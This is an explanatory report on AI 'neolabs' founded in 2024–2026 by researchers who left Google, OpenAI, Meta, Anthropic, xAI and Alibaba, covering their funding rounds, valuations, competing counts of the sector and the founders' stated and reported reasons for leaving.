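# Leading AI researchers who left large companies to found their own laboratories in 2026

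## What a neolab is and how the departures began

A neolab is a young company, usually founded by research scientists, that puts long-term technical breakthroughs before products. In 2025 and 2026 many well-known artificial intelligence (AI) researchers left Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other companies to start neolabs. Most raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars before they had anything to sell.

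*The Rise of Agent Labs* (2025), an article in a newsletter for AI engineers, credits the word "neolab" to Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at the news site The Information. She used it for start-ups trying approaches to AI research that OpenAI and Anthropic had overlooked. The newsletter's editors disagreed with the term and preferred to talk about "agent labs", start-ups that grow fast without training a leading language model of their own. A neolab, by contrast, generally trains its own models. According to Sina Tech's Chinese article *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026), it does so in search of a breakthrough, and any product follows from the research.

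*The Rise of the NeoLab*, a 2026 report by Rosenberg and Kotite for the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, adds that the founders typically come from leading AI companies or universities. Newspapers often call the companies they left "tech giants", which fits Google and Meta but is loose for OpenAI and Anthropic, which many of the founders left and which began as breakaway laboratories themselves. Some founders did not leave a company. Stanford professors founded Noeri, which raised $110 million from the venture firm Menlo and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Dina (2026) reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. The Radical report also identifies teams that formed at universities and raised money without ever having worked in industry.

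Most of the founders left companies better described as "large labs", meaning established developers of the strongest AI models. In 2026 these are Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their best products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Forecasters need a more precise definition, so FutureSearch, a forecasting company, counts a released model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. For a laboratory that releases nothing, it relies on press reporting and independent experts.

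### Money and compute

Start-ups raise money in rounds by selling new shares to investors, and the seed round is the first substantial sale. A software company of the 2010s could often find its market with a few million dollars, but neolabs raise far larger seed rounds. Discovery Loop, the new company of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* news feed. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose stated in its charter (here, faster scientific progress) alongside the interests of shareholders.

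A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. In January 2026 a neolab called Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to a press report that Low (2026) reposted. If the $1.5 billion includes the new money, as it usually does, the investors bought 12% of the company. The company did not receive $1.5 billion, and nobody had offered to buy all of it for that sum. Headlines about neolabs use both the amount raised and the valuation, often without distinguishing them, and the valuation is nearly always larger.

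Radical estimates that a typical neolab spends well over half its money on compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run its models. It adds that venture capital alone rarely pays for computing on the scale of the frontier, so neolabs also sign deals with chipmakers and cloud companies, some of which become shareholders. Radical says a guaranteed supply of computing capacity over several years is now the scarce resource, rather than money, and a laboratory that has one may get ahead of a richer rival that does not.

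This helps to explain why Nvidia is so often among the owners. Palazzolo, in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI*, reported that Nvidia put $800 million into a single funding round for the neolab Reflection AI. Nvidia sells the chips most neolabs depend on, so part of what it invests is likely to come back as orders. A large round that includes Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence that outsiders believe in the research than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

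### The breakaways before 2024

Investors who back a new laboratory against the large ones usually point to companies that were once in the same position, such as OpenAI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers founded it in 2015. After a few years of broader exploration, the company bet its future on the unproven idea that the transformer, a neural network design from Google, would gain new abilities if researchers made it much larger and trained it on much more data. OpenAI's GPT models confirmed this, and the idea became the common view in the industry after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

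Cohere followed in 2019. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote Google's transformer paper, founded it with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst, and they focused on businesses instead of consumers. In 2021 the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with five colleagues to found Anthropic. They shared OpenAI's belief in scaling up models but spoke more openly about safety, and they later concentrated on models that write software.

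OpenAI and Anthropic now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and Radical calls them "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. They show that this is possible, but not how often it happens, and other start-ups from the same years did less well. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, whose founders included well-known former Google researchers, all stopped being independent model developers in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively took their leaders. Each deal was an acquihire, in which a larger company takes over a start-up's staff, with or without buying the company. A newcomer would also now need much more money to match the large labs' computing than the $5.3 billion that, by Radical's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT.

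By early 2024 the field looked closed to new companies. Training a competitive model seemed too expensive for a start-up, and a handful of companies employed most of the leading researchers. The big cloud providers had also each chosen a partner; Microsoft had chosen OpenAI and Amazon had chosen Anthropic. In June 2024 Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was a safe form of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The company raised $1 billion within four months without a public plan for building it.

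Radical Ventures dates the boom from that announcement. Until then, venture funding for model developers other than the frontier labs had stayed below $1 billion a quarter, and afterwards it climbed. Safe Superintelligence was probably not the only cause, since other researcher-led companies, such as Thinking Machines, World Labs and Reflection, were taking shape at around the same time. But it showed them that investors would fund a team and an aim. According to Radical, the neolab gave researchers a third option besides working at a big technology company or joining an early-stage start-up.

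Neolabs raised a little over $40 billion in total, most of it late. Radical estimates that in a single year they raised about seven times the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised early on, or roughly $37 billion. Nearly five times the $5.3 billion, or roughly $26 billion, came in the last two quarters of that year.

### How many neolabs there are

In January 2026 researchers and investors generally put the number of neolabs "in the dozens", according to the report that Low reposted. By October general newspapers were explaining the word to their readers. Business Standard's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), published in India on 22 October, presented safety as a theme shared by many of the laboratories, which want to build ever more capable systems that still do what people intend. It cited a report in The Economist that 29 neolabs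 had started over two years and raised $23 billion between them, and that only about a third had a commercial product. Velázquez's *Neolabs*, published the same day in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, introduced them as companies that draw millions in investment although they have no products yet.

Two investors have published much higher numbers. Radical counts more than 40 neolabs with more than $40 billion. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture fund, counts 119 with $94.3 billion, in a report that Sina Tech carried in Chinese in September 2026.

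| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | Average per neolab | Period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, as relayed by Business Standard | 29 | $23 billion | $793 million | companies started over two years | independent research laboratories |
| Radical Ventures | more than 40 | more than $40 billion | about $1 billion | since 2024 | researcher-led model developers, with examples from North America and Europe |
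| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | $792 million | money invested since 2024 | also robots, defence and drug discovery; United States, China and Europe |

Different definitions probably account for most of the gap. Leonis includes makers of humanoid robots, autonomous systems for defence, and laboratories that look for new drugs and materials. It also includes Mistral, a French developer of language models that has not put off selling products and has annual revenue of about $400 million. Radical is stricter and separates neolabs from other "model providers". Of the 13 model providers in North America and Europe that have raised a billion dollars or more in a round since the start of 2025, it classes eight as neolabs. In Radical's breakdown of the market, neolabs that pursue general intelligence, rather than a model for a particular field, account for only $15 billion of its total, which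 is less than The Economist's figure.

The figures cover similar-sounding periods but count different things. The Economist's figure, as Business Standard reports it, covers companies founded within a two-year window. Leonis counts money invested since 2024, regardless of when the company was founded, so its total includes Mistral, which was founded in 2023. Radical's report refers to "the next three years" after June 2024, a period that has not yet ended, while the firm's summary of it says "since 2024". A count's end date matters even more than its start date. If neolabs raised some $26 billion in two quarters, Radical's total would have been only about $14 billion half a year earlier.

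Region matters chiefly because Western lists can leave out Chinese companies. American and Chinese companies together hold 83% of the disclosed capital in Leonis's data, but none of the neolabs that Radical names is Chinese. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), whose title means "A hundred days after leaving the big companies, they became unicorns", found at least nine AI companies that had reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026, and four of them were Chinese. Some of the nine are hard to class as neolabs. One makes robotic hands and already turns a profit, and another belongs to Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, who is not a research scientist.

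Leonis counts about four times as many companies as The Economist and about four times as much money, so both average roughly $790 million per laboratory. The match is partly luck, and a few very large sums make the average a poor guide to a typical neolab. Safe Superintelligence alone has reportedly raised $8 billion. If The Economist's total includes that money, the other 28 laboratories average about $540 million. Eight of more than 40 companies, or about one in five, had first rounds of a billion dollars, which Radical describes as frequent. In Leonis's data, the 26 laboratories with cheap experiments and a quick route to sales have 8% of the capital, an average of some $290 million each, while the 60 with costly research and a slow route to sales average more than $900 million. Noeri's $110 million and Flapping Airplanes' $180 million are far below the overall average.

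Both of the larger counts come from firms that invest in AI start-ups. Radical has the more direct interest. It funds World Labs, Decart, Inherent, Periodic Labs and Ricursive Intelligence, among others, and led Discovery Loop's seed round. Its report ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. A picture of a large, fast-growing field helps such a firm attract founders and money. Leonis Capital is a much smaller investor. It announced a second fund of $25 million, about a fiftieth of Discovery Loop's seed round, and could not take a meaningful stake in the giant rounds that make up most of its total. Leonis argues in its report that much of this capital suits governments and large corporations better than venture funds. That argument favours the cheaper laboratories that a fund of its size can afford.

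The Economist's $23 billion and Radical's $15 billion are the closest estimates for researcher-led companies that work on general-purpose AI. The $94.3 billion covers investment in a wider group, research-heavy AI companies of almost every kind on three continents. These differences do not make the figures wrong, and The Economist's lower count is not automatically the best one.

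## The researchers who left Google

Two of the billion-dollar seed rounds of 2026 went to companies whose founders came from Google. Jeff Dean and three colleagues announced in August that they were leaving to start Discovery Loop in Palo Alto, California. David Silver had left Google DeepMind by January and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper also left Google, but the table leaves them out because they joined established rivals.

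| Founder | Post at Google | Departure | New company | Completed funding | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Dean | chief scientist of Google DeepMind | announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop (chief executive) | $1.2 billion | to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google senior fellow | announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop | as above | joint statement with Dean |
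| Oriol Vinyals | research vice-president at Google DeepMind, former co-lead of the Gemini models | announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop | as above | joint statement with Dean |
| Quoc Le | researcher, co-founder of the Google Brain team | announced 5 August 2026 | Discovery Loop | as above | joint statement with Dean |
| David Silver | head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind | by January 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human writing |

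### The Discovery Loop departure

On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told the staff of Google DeepMind that Dean was leaving after 27 years. Google published his message, with one from DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Dean wanted "to try something new" and that he and Ghemawat were launching an independent public benefit corporation, with Google as a founding investor. Pichai did not name Vinyals or Le, but GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that all four were leaving together.

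In the same announcement, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. A Google spokesperson denied that one move caused the other, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and Pichai's and Dean's accounts fit that denial reasonably well. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing the new role for a long time, whereas Dean told Wired, as GeekWire relayed, that the idea for Discovery Loop had come together only in recent weeks.

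Dean and Ghemawat are best known for their work on computing infrastructure. They met at the research arm of Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and joined Google together in 1999, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *80亿！前谷歌首席科学家拿新融资，Hinton、李飞飞都押注了* (2026; "8 billion [yuan]! Google's former chief scientist lands new funding, with Hinton and Fei-Fei Li betting on it"). Google then had about 20 employees. They helped to build the software that let it store and search the web on thousands of ordinary machines. MapReduce, for example, splits a very large computing job into pieces, runs them on many computers at once and combines the results. Dean later moved into AI. He co-founded the research team Google Brain in 2011, later headed Google's AI work, became chief scientist in 2023 and shared the technical leadership of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

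In 2014 Vinyals, Le and Ilya Sutskever, all then at Google, published a method for training a neural network to turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. The method was an important step towards today's language models. Vinyals later led AlphaStar, a program that reached the top human level at the strategy game StarCraft II. Le worked on neural architecture search, in which a program tries out designs for neural networks and keeps the ones that work. Discovery Loop aims to do something similar for machine learning research as a whole.

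Discovery Loop has a much longer list on its home page, where it says its four founders have collectively pioneered or led more than 20 products, systems and methods. These include Google Search, Google Translate, Google's own AI chips and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The company does not divide the credit among the founders. Hundreds of other people worked on these projects, so the list is better evidence of the founders' seniority and range than of what four people can build alone. The company also says the founders include three of the most-cited researchers in AI and two of the most-cited in distributed systems, the study of many computers working as one. Since there are only four founders, at least one, presumably Dean, is in both groups.

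### Why the four left

Dean's public reasons for leaving are all about the new work. Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, reprinted the messages in which Dean announced the company. In them, Jacobs and Dean present it as the project of old friends who have worked together for 14 to 30 years, some since before Google existed, and want to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and learning from the result.

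The small size of the team seems to have been part of the attraction. In a commencement address in June, two months before the announcement, Dean told computer science graduates at the University of Washington about getting the "itch" to join a start-up in 1999 and said that software lets small groups have an enormous effect on the world, GeekWire reported. On its home page, the company imagines "a handful of people" doing research faster and better than massive teams do today. That idea is hard to test at Google DeepMind, which has thousands of staff and a flagship product to keep up to date.

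Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that the wider run of exits stemmed from cash-heavy offers from rivals, sinking morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Axios added that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement allowing the Pentagon to use Google's technology.

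Not all of these motives fit the Discovery Loop founders. Someone who mainly wanted OpenAI shares would have joined OpenAI, and none of the four has publicly tied his exit to the Pentagon agreement. Frustration with Google's progress is more plausible, particularly for Vinyals, who had helped to lead Gemini. No public statement by the founders supports it, but their silence is weak evidence either way, because they took Google's money and, for at least the first year, its computing power, and so had good reason not to criticize the company.

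Discovery Loop's legal form is also part of its stated purpose. The company's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), describes it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a fairly loose commitment. In Delaware, only shareholders who together hold a large enough stake, generally 2%, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, so scientists or patients who thought the company had neglected its mission could not sue.

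### From a $10 billion report to a $1.2 billion round

The founders had chosen their investors before the public heard of the company. They showed slides to a handful of venture firms, and Jacobs wrote in the week of the launch that Radical Ventures had seen the slides "just a few weeks back". Radical and Khosla Ventures agreed to lead the funding round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet agreed to take part. The round was still open in August, when Dean wrote that he expected to close it over the next few weeks.

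That month Business Insider reported that Discovery Loop was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 2 December Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the round had closed at $1.2 billion and that investors had wanted to put in more than the company would take.

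Stanciuc noted that the company did not disclose its valuation, so the $10 billion is only a figure from talks. At that valuation, the investors would have bought 12% of the company if the figure included the new money, or slightly less than 11% if it did not.

In a mid-November forecast, FutureSearch cited press reports that Discovery Loop was seeking a valuation of $50 billion, a fivefold rise from $10 billion in a few months for a company with no product on sale. FutureSearch found no sign that a deal at that price had closed, so the figure may show little more than what the founders hope for. Its own middle estimate was a valuation of $25 billion at the company's first share sale at a known price led by an investor other than Alphabet. It gave a one-in-ten chance of $75 billion or more, and about a one-in-five chance that no such sale would become public by the end of 2027.

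More than 200 individuals also invested. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, the Nobel-winning biochemist Jennifer Doudna, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet. They can judge the research better than most investors, but Hinton, Li and Cerf have all worked at Google, and LeCun and Li have each co-founded a neolab. Stanciuc reported that Vinyals has also joined a venture fund that LeCun started. Their support probably reflects long acquaintance with the founders at least as much as any study of the founders' plans.

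Discovery Loop had 43 people by early December. Dean wrote that thousands had applied within a day of the launch and that the company held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly at a café because it had no office yet. The seed round comes to about $28 million per person, far more than even very well-paid researchers would cost for several years, so most of the money is presumably for computing. 智东西 reported that Dean was chief executive and that the company had not announced the other three founders' roles.

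Dean also claimed that, "based on various metrics", productivity per person was at least ten times what his staff had seen elsewhere, but he didn't name the metrics or say what he was comparing against. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated loops to improve its own systems, and it has shown early results to a few companies but not to the public. There is solid evidence that Discovery Loop can raise money and hire, but so far very little evidence of how well its research works.

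### David Silver and Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's departure came first and attracted less notice, perhaps because he left a research post rather than one of the company's top jobs. He spent more than a decade at DeepMind, where he was the lead developer of AlphaGo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI 'superlearner'* (2026). In 2016 AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before most experts expected it. Silver headed DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions. He is also a professor at University College London, according to Quartz (2026).

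Silver says he started the company because he disagrees with most of the industry on scientific grounds. According to Constantin's *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (2026), he argues that large language models cannot reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have already written. He wants systems that act in simulated worlds and discover things nobody has written down. The company's mission statement describes the goal as making "first contact with superintelligence", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), published by its law firm, Cooley.

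*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) cites British company records showing that George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after he had officially left DeepMind. A month later Rose ceased to be a "person with significant control", the term in British law for someone who has more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or comparable influence. He stepped down as a director in July. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped get the company running.

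Heather Gorham, then a partner at the Seattle venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024 in case he ever decided to leave DeepMind. Flying Fish later made the first investment in his company. Researchers like Silver evidently do not need to look for funding, and some of the pressure to leave a large lab comes from investors who choose a founder before a company exists.

The Financial Times reported on February 17 that Silver was raising a $1 billion seed round at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab*. Two days later, The Next Web's *David Silver is chasing superhuman intelligence with a $1bn seed* (2026) reported that the venture firm Sequoia Capital was leading the round and that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were in talks to join.

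The round closed on slightly different terms. On 27 April Ineffable announced that it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, in Europe's largest seed round to date. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. Nvidia and Google took part, but Microsoft was not among the investors named in the main press reports. According to a report relayed by Quartz, Nvidia's venture arm invested at least $250 million, which would be more than a fifth of the total.

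The British government is also a shareholder. It announced that its Sovereign AI initiative and the state-owned British Business Bank would both invest to strengthen AI development in Britain, Muvija M reported for Reuters. The bank invested $20 million, less than 2% of the round. An investment of that size gives the government an interest in the company's success but hardly any say in how Silver runs it.

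| Date in 2026 | Company | Stage | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ineffable Intelligence | reported talks | $1 billion | $4 billion before the new money |
| 27 April | Ineffable Intelligence | completed | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion including the new money |
| August | Discovery Loop | reported talks | about $1 billion | about $10 billion |
| by mid-November | Discovery Loop | reported aim for a later round | not known | $50 billion |
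| 2 December | Discovery Loop | completed | $1.2 billion | not disclosed |

Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation included $1.1 billion of new money, so the company was valued at $4 billion before the investment, the same figure reported in February. The press had the price right more than two months early, which is some reason to take the $10 billion reported for Discovery Loop seriously. But this is only one case, and a company that gets a worse price than it asked for has good reason not to disclose it. If the $10 billion figure is correct, Dean and his colleagues sold 11 or 12% of their company, about half the share Silver sold of his (nearly 22%), for slightly more money.

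### The six later "cofounders"

In September 2026 six people changed their LinkedIn profiles to list themselves as cofounders of Ineffable Intelligence, which was then ten months old. Ineffable confirmed the appointments to Kahn but declined to comment further.

Four of them had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind. Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar, will lead it at Ineffable. Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied how AI systems learn to cooperate or compete with each other, will oversee the science team. Chris Apps, who managed large research projects at DeepMind, is head of "mission acceleration". Lasse Espeholt, who helped build Google's MetNet weather models, is responsible for computing and engineering strategy. The other two are Alexandre Laterre and Gorham. Laterre, former head of research at the London AI company InstaDeep, will oversee research engineering. Gorham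 has moved from Flying Fish to work on computing, fundraising and operations.

Constantin correctly pointed out that none of the six had founded the company, although Gorham comes close because her firm was the first to invest. Silver does not consider Rose, who set the company up, a cofounder. "Cofounder" is evidently a title that Silver can give, and it probably helps to recruit senior people who could have started their own companies. In a count of the founders Google has lost, Silver counts once, and his four DeepMind colleagues are better counted as hires.

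Apps, Czarnecki and Oh all worked on AlphaStar, and Constantin sees their appointments as an attempt to rebuild a team from the years before DeepMind reorganised around Gemini. This seems right for those three. It also suggests that one reason Silver left was that the kind of research he is known for had become less central at Google, though he has not said so himself. Vinyals, who also worked on AlphaStar, is at the other company, Discovery Loop.

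### Other founders from Google

Recursive Superintelligence has a more mixed team. Its leader, Richard Socher, did not come from Google, but some of his cofounders have worked there. *Recursive Superintelligence*, an account by GV, one of the company's investors, names seven of the cofounders and lists Google DeepMind among the places where they did research. Tim Rocktäschel led a team at DeepMind while he was a professor at University College London. Alexey Dosovitskiy was first author of Google's Vision Transformer paper, which applied the design behind language models to images. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, advised DeepMind. The others include Josh Tobin, formerly of OpenAI, and Yuandong Tian, formerly of Meta.

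The founders want to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. *Star AI researcher's new lab in talks for $4 billion valuation*, a press report reposted by Telecomlive, described negotiations to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of roughly $4 billion before the new money. The venture firms GV and Greycroft were discussing whether to lead the round. The people who described the talks warned that the details could change, so the $4 billion figure is provisional, like the August figure for Discovery Loop and unlike the one from Ineffable's completed round. GV, formerly called Google Ventures, is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet or one of its companies has backed all three of these neolabs.

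Recursive Superintelligence is easy to confuse with Ricursive Intelligence, a company in Radical's portfolio. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led Google's work on using AI to design chips, founded Ricursive in 2025. Other former Google researchers also started neolabs before 2026. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo with Silver. Ekin Dogus Cubuk left DeepMind in 2025 to found Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus of OpenAI. The people who left in 2026 were more senior. Dean, for example, had been at Google for almost its whole history and was its chief scientist when he left.

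## The researchers who left OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba

Many of the best-known founders from companies other than Google had left well before 2026. The table lists nine people and one group by date of leaving. Three of the people left in 2024, three in 2025 and three in 2026, and Behnam Neyshabur's group had left Anthropic by early 2026.

| Left | Founder | Former post | New company | Money raised | Latest reported valuation |
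|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | chief scientist, OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | $32 billion (April 2025) |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati | chief technology officer, OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| September 2024 | Bob McGrew | head of research, OpenAI | Arda | $232 million | $1.5 billion |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | co-founder, xAI | River AI | $1.1 billion | not known |
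| 2025 | Eric Zelikman | researcher, xAI | Humans& | $480 million | $4.48 billion |
| November 2025 (told Meta) | Yann LeCun | chief AI scientist, Meta | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | about $4.5 billion |
| by early 2026 | Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues | researchers, Anthropic | Mirendil | $200 million | about $1 billion |
| January 2026 | Jerry Tworek | vice-president of research, OpenAI | Core Automation | $100 million | $1 billion |
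| March 2026 | Lin Junyang | head of the Qwen models, Alibaba | 语用科技 | $220 million | about $2 billion |
| July 2026 | Miles Wang | researcher, OpenAI | no name yet | none confirmed | $2 billion (talks, disputed) |

These companies have raised about $13.4 billion, including some $8.4 billion in 2026. The three people who left OpenAI in 2024 raised about three-quarters of the total. Tworek and Lin, the only people in the table who left in 2026 and have completed a round, raised $320 million between them, or about 2%. Jeff Dean's and David Silver's companies raised seven times as much, so former Google researchers raised most of the money that went to people who left in 2026.

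News coverage can make an old departure look recent. *OpenAI's former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) described McGrew's company in October 2026, two years after McGrew left OpenAI.

### OpenAI

In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever helped OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said he regretted it and voted to bring Altman back. He left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he said in his farewell statement he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

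A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In their founding statement, the three promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders had not explained how they would cover their costs or earn their investors a return. Gross left in June 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive. In a message to staff and investors, published on the company's *Updates* (2025) page, Sutskever acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy the laboratory and said he would rather see the work through.

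The company raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. In the spring of 2025 it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Greenoaks. That meant its valuation had risen more than sixfold in about seven months, although it had no product or published results. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had become shareholders, and that Google's cloud business had agreed to sell the company access to Google's AI chips.

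Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence again in July 2026, after the laboratory gave the chipmaker a rare look at its research. NVIDIA (2026) called this a "substantial investment", but the two companies did not publish the sum or a new valuation. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports, and the $32 billion valuation dates from more than a year before the deal. The deal includes Nvidia's next generation of chips and should increase the laboratory's compute tenfold within a year.

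Estimates of Safe Superintelligence's total funding differ by about $4 billion. The Economist's figure of $8 billion, which Business Standard repeated, is the sum of the three known investments of $1 billion, $2 billion and $5 billion. But the data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026) ("Ilya wins a heavy bet from Jensen Huang"), which would bring the total to $12 billion. If PitchBook is right, the press missed about $4 billion. This is possible because the company never announced its 2025 round, but the lower figure is easier to trace.

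The same article counted 33 people on LinkedIn who listed the company as their employer. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), a late-August article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, put the staff at more than 50 and quoted an investor who expected the company's first language model within days. By mid-November the company had released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

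Most accounts attribute Sutskever's departure to his concern for safety. According to Globes, he wanted to limit language models to keep them safe, while Altman wanted a profitable company. Sutskever's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports this, though his complaint was about Altman's conduct. He said he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his farewell statement, in which he endorsed Altman's leadership. Farewell statements are seldom candid, so the sworn testimony is probably the better guide to his opinion of Altman. But it concerned the events of 2023, and he did not offer it as his reason for leaving six months later.

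Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and said she wanted time and room to explore on her own, according to Fortune's *Schulman Left OpenAI in August 2025*. Within a month she was reportedly discussing a funding round of more than $100 million. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, eventually raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It has since sought more at a valuation of around $50 billion but has not closed a deal. Her early hires from OpenAI included Christian Gibson, from the supercomputing team, and Jonathan Lachman, who had run special projects.

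Thinking Machines wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, it already has a product, Tinker, which lets researchers and developers adapt existing models to their needs. It has had more trouble keeping its people. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January that three members of the founding team were returning to OpenAI.

In video testimony for the same lawsuit, Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony suggests that the polite explanation from 2024 was incomplete. Like Sutskever's testimony, however, it is evidence of a bad working relationship and not a stated reason for leaving.

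Jerry Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, is the most senior OpenAI researcher in the table to have left in 2026. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and led the development of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. He announced his departure on 5 January, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast episode recorded a few days later. Axios (2026) reported that Core Automation had hired heavily from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

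Tworek told colleagues in a memo that he was leaving because he wanted "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (TechBriefly, 2026). TechBriefly also relayed a Financial Times report, based on interviews with ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. According to the summary in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, Wired's sources said OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over the direction of research.

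Tworek's own words were "hard to do", but later accounts put his complaint more strongly. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports him as saying that this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible at OpenAI. The Decoder's report on his fundraising gives a milder version, that it was no longer a priority there.

OpenAI had backed an unproven idea of Tworek's before. 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年* ("Former OpenAI research vice-president: human researchers have two years left"), summarised an interview in which Tworek said that the reasoning models grew out of years of groundwork. He credited Pachocki, among others, with giving the project a large share of compute at the decisive moment. So Tworek seems to think that OpenAI does sometimes take risks. His next idea departs further from what OpenAI already sells, because he wants to replace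 the transformer with a design capable of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training without losing what it knew.

He set out to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. The first round raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel, according to *Core Automation*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. By May the company was discussing raising another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, and in August it told the American securities regulator that it hoped to raise up to $500 million. Investors last reportedly bought in at the $1 billion valuation, although Sacra lists the $4 billion target as the latest.

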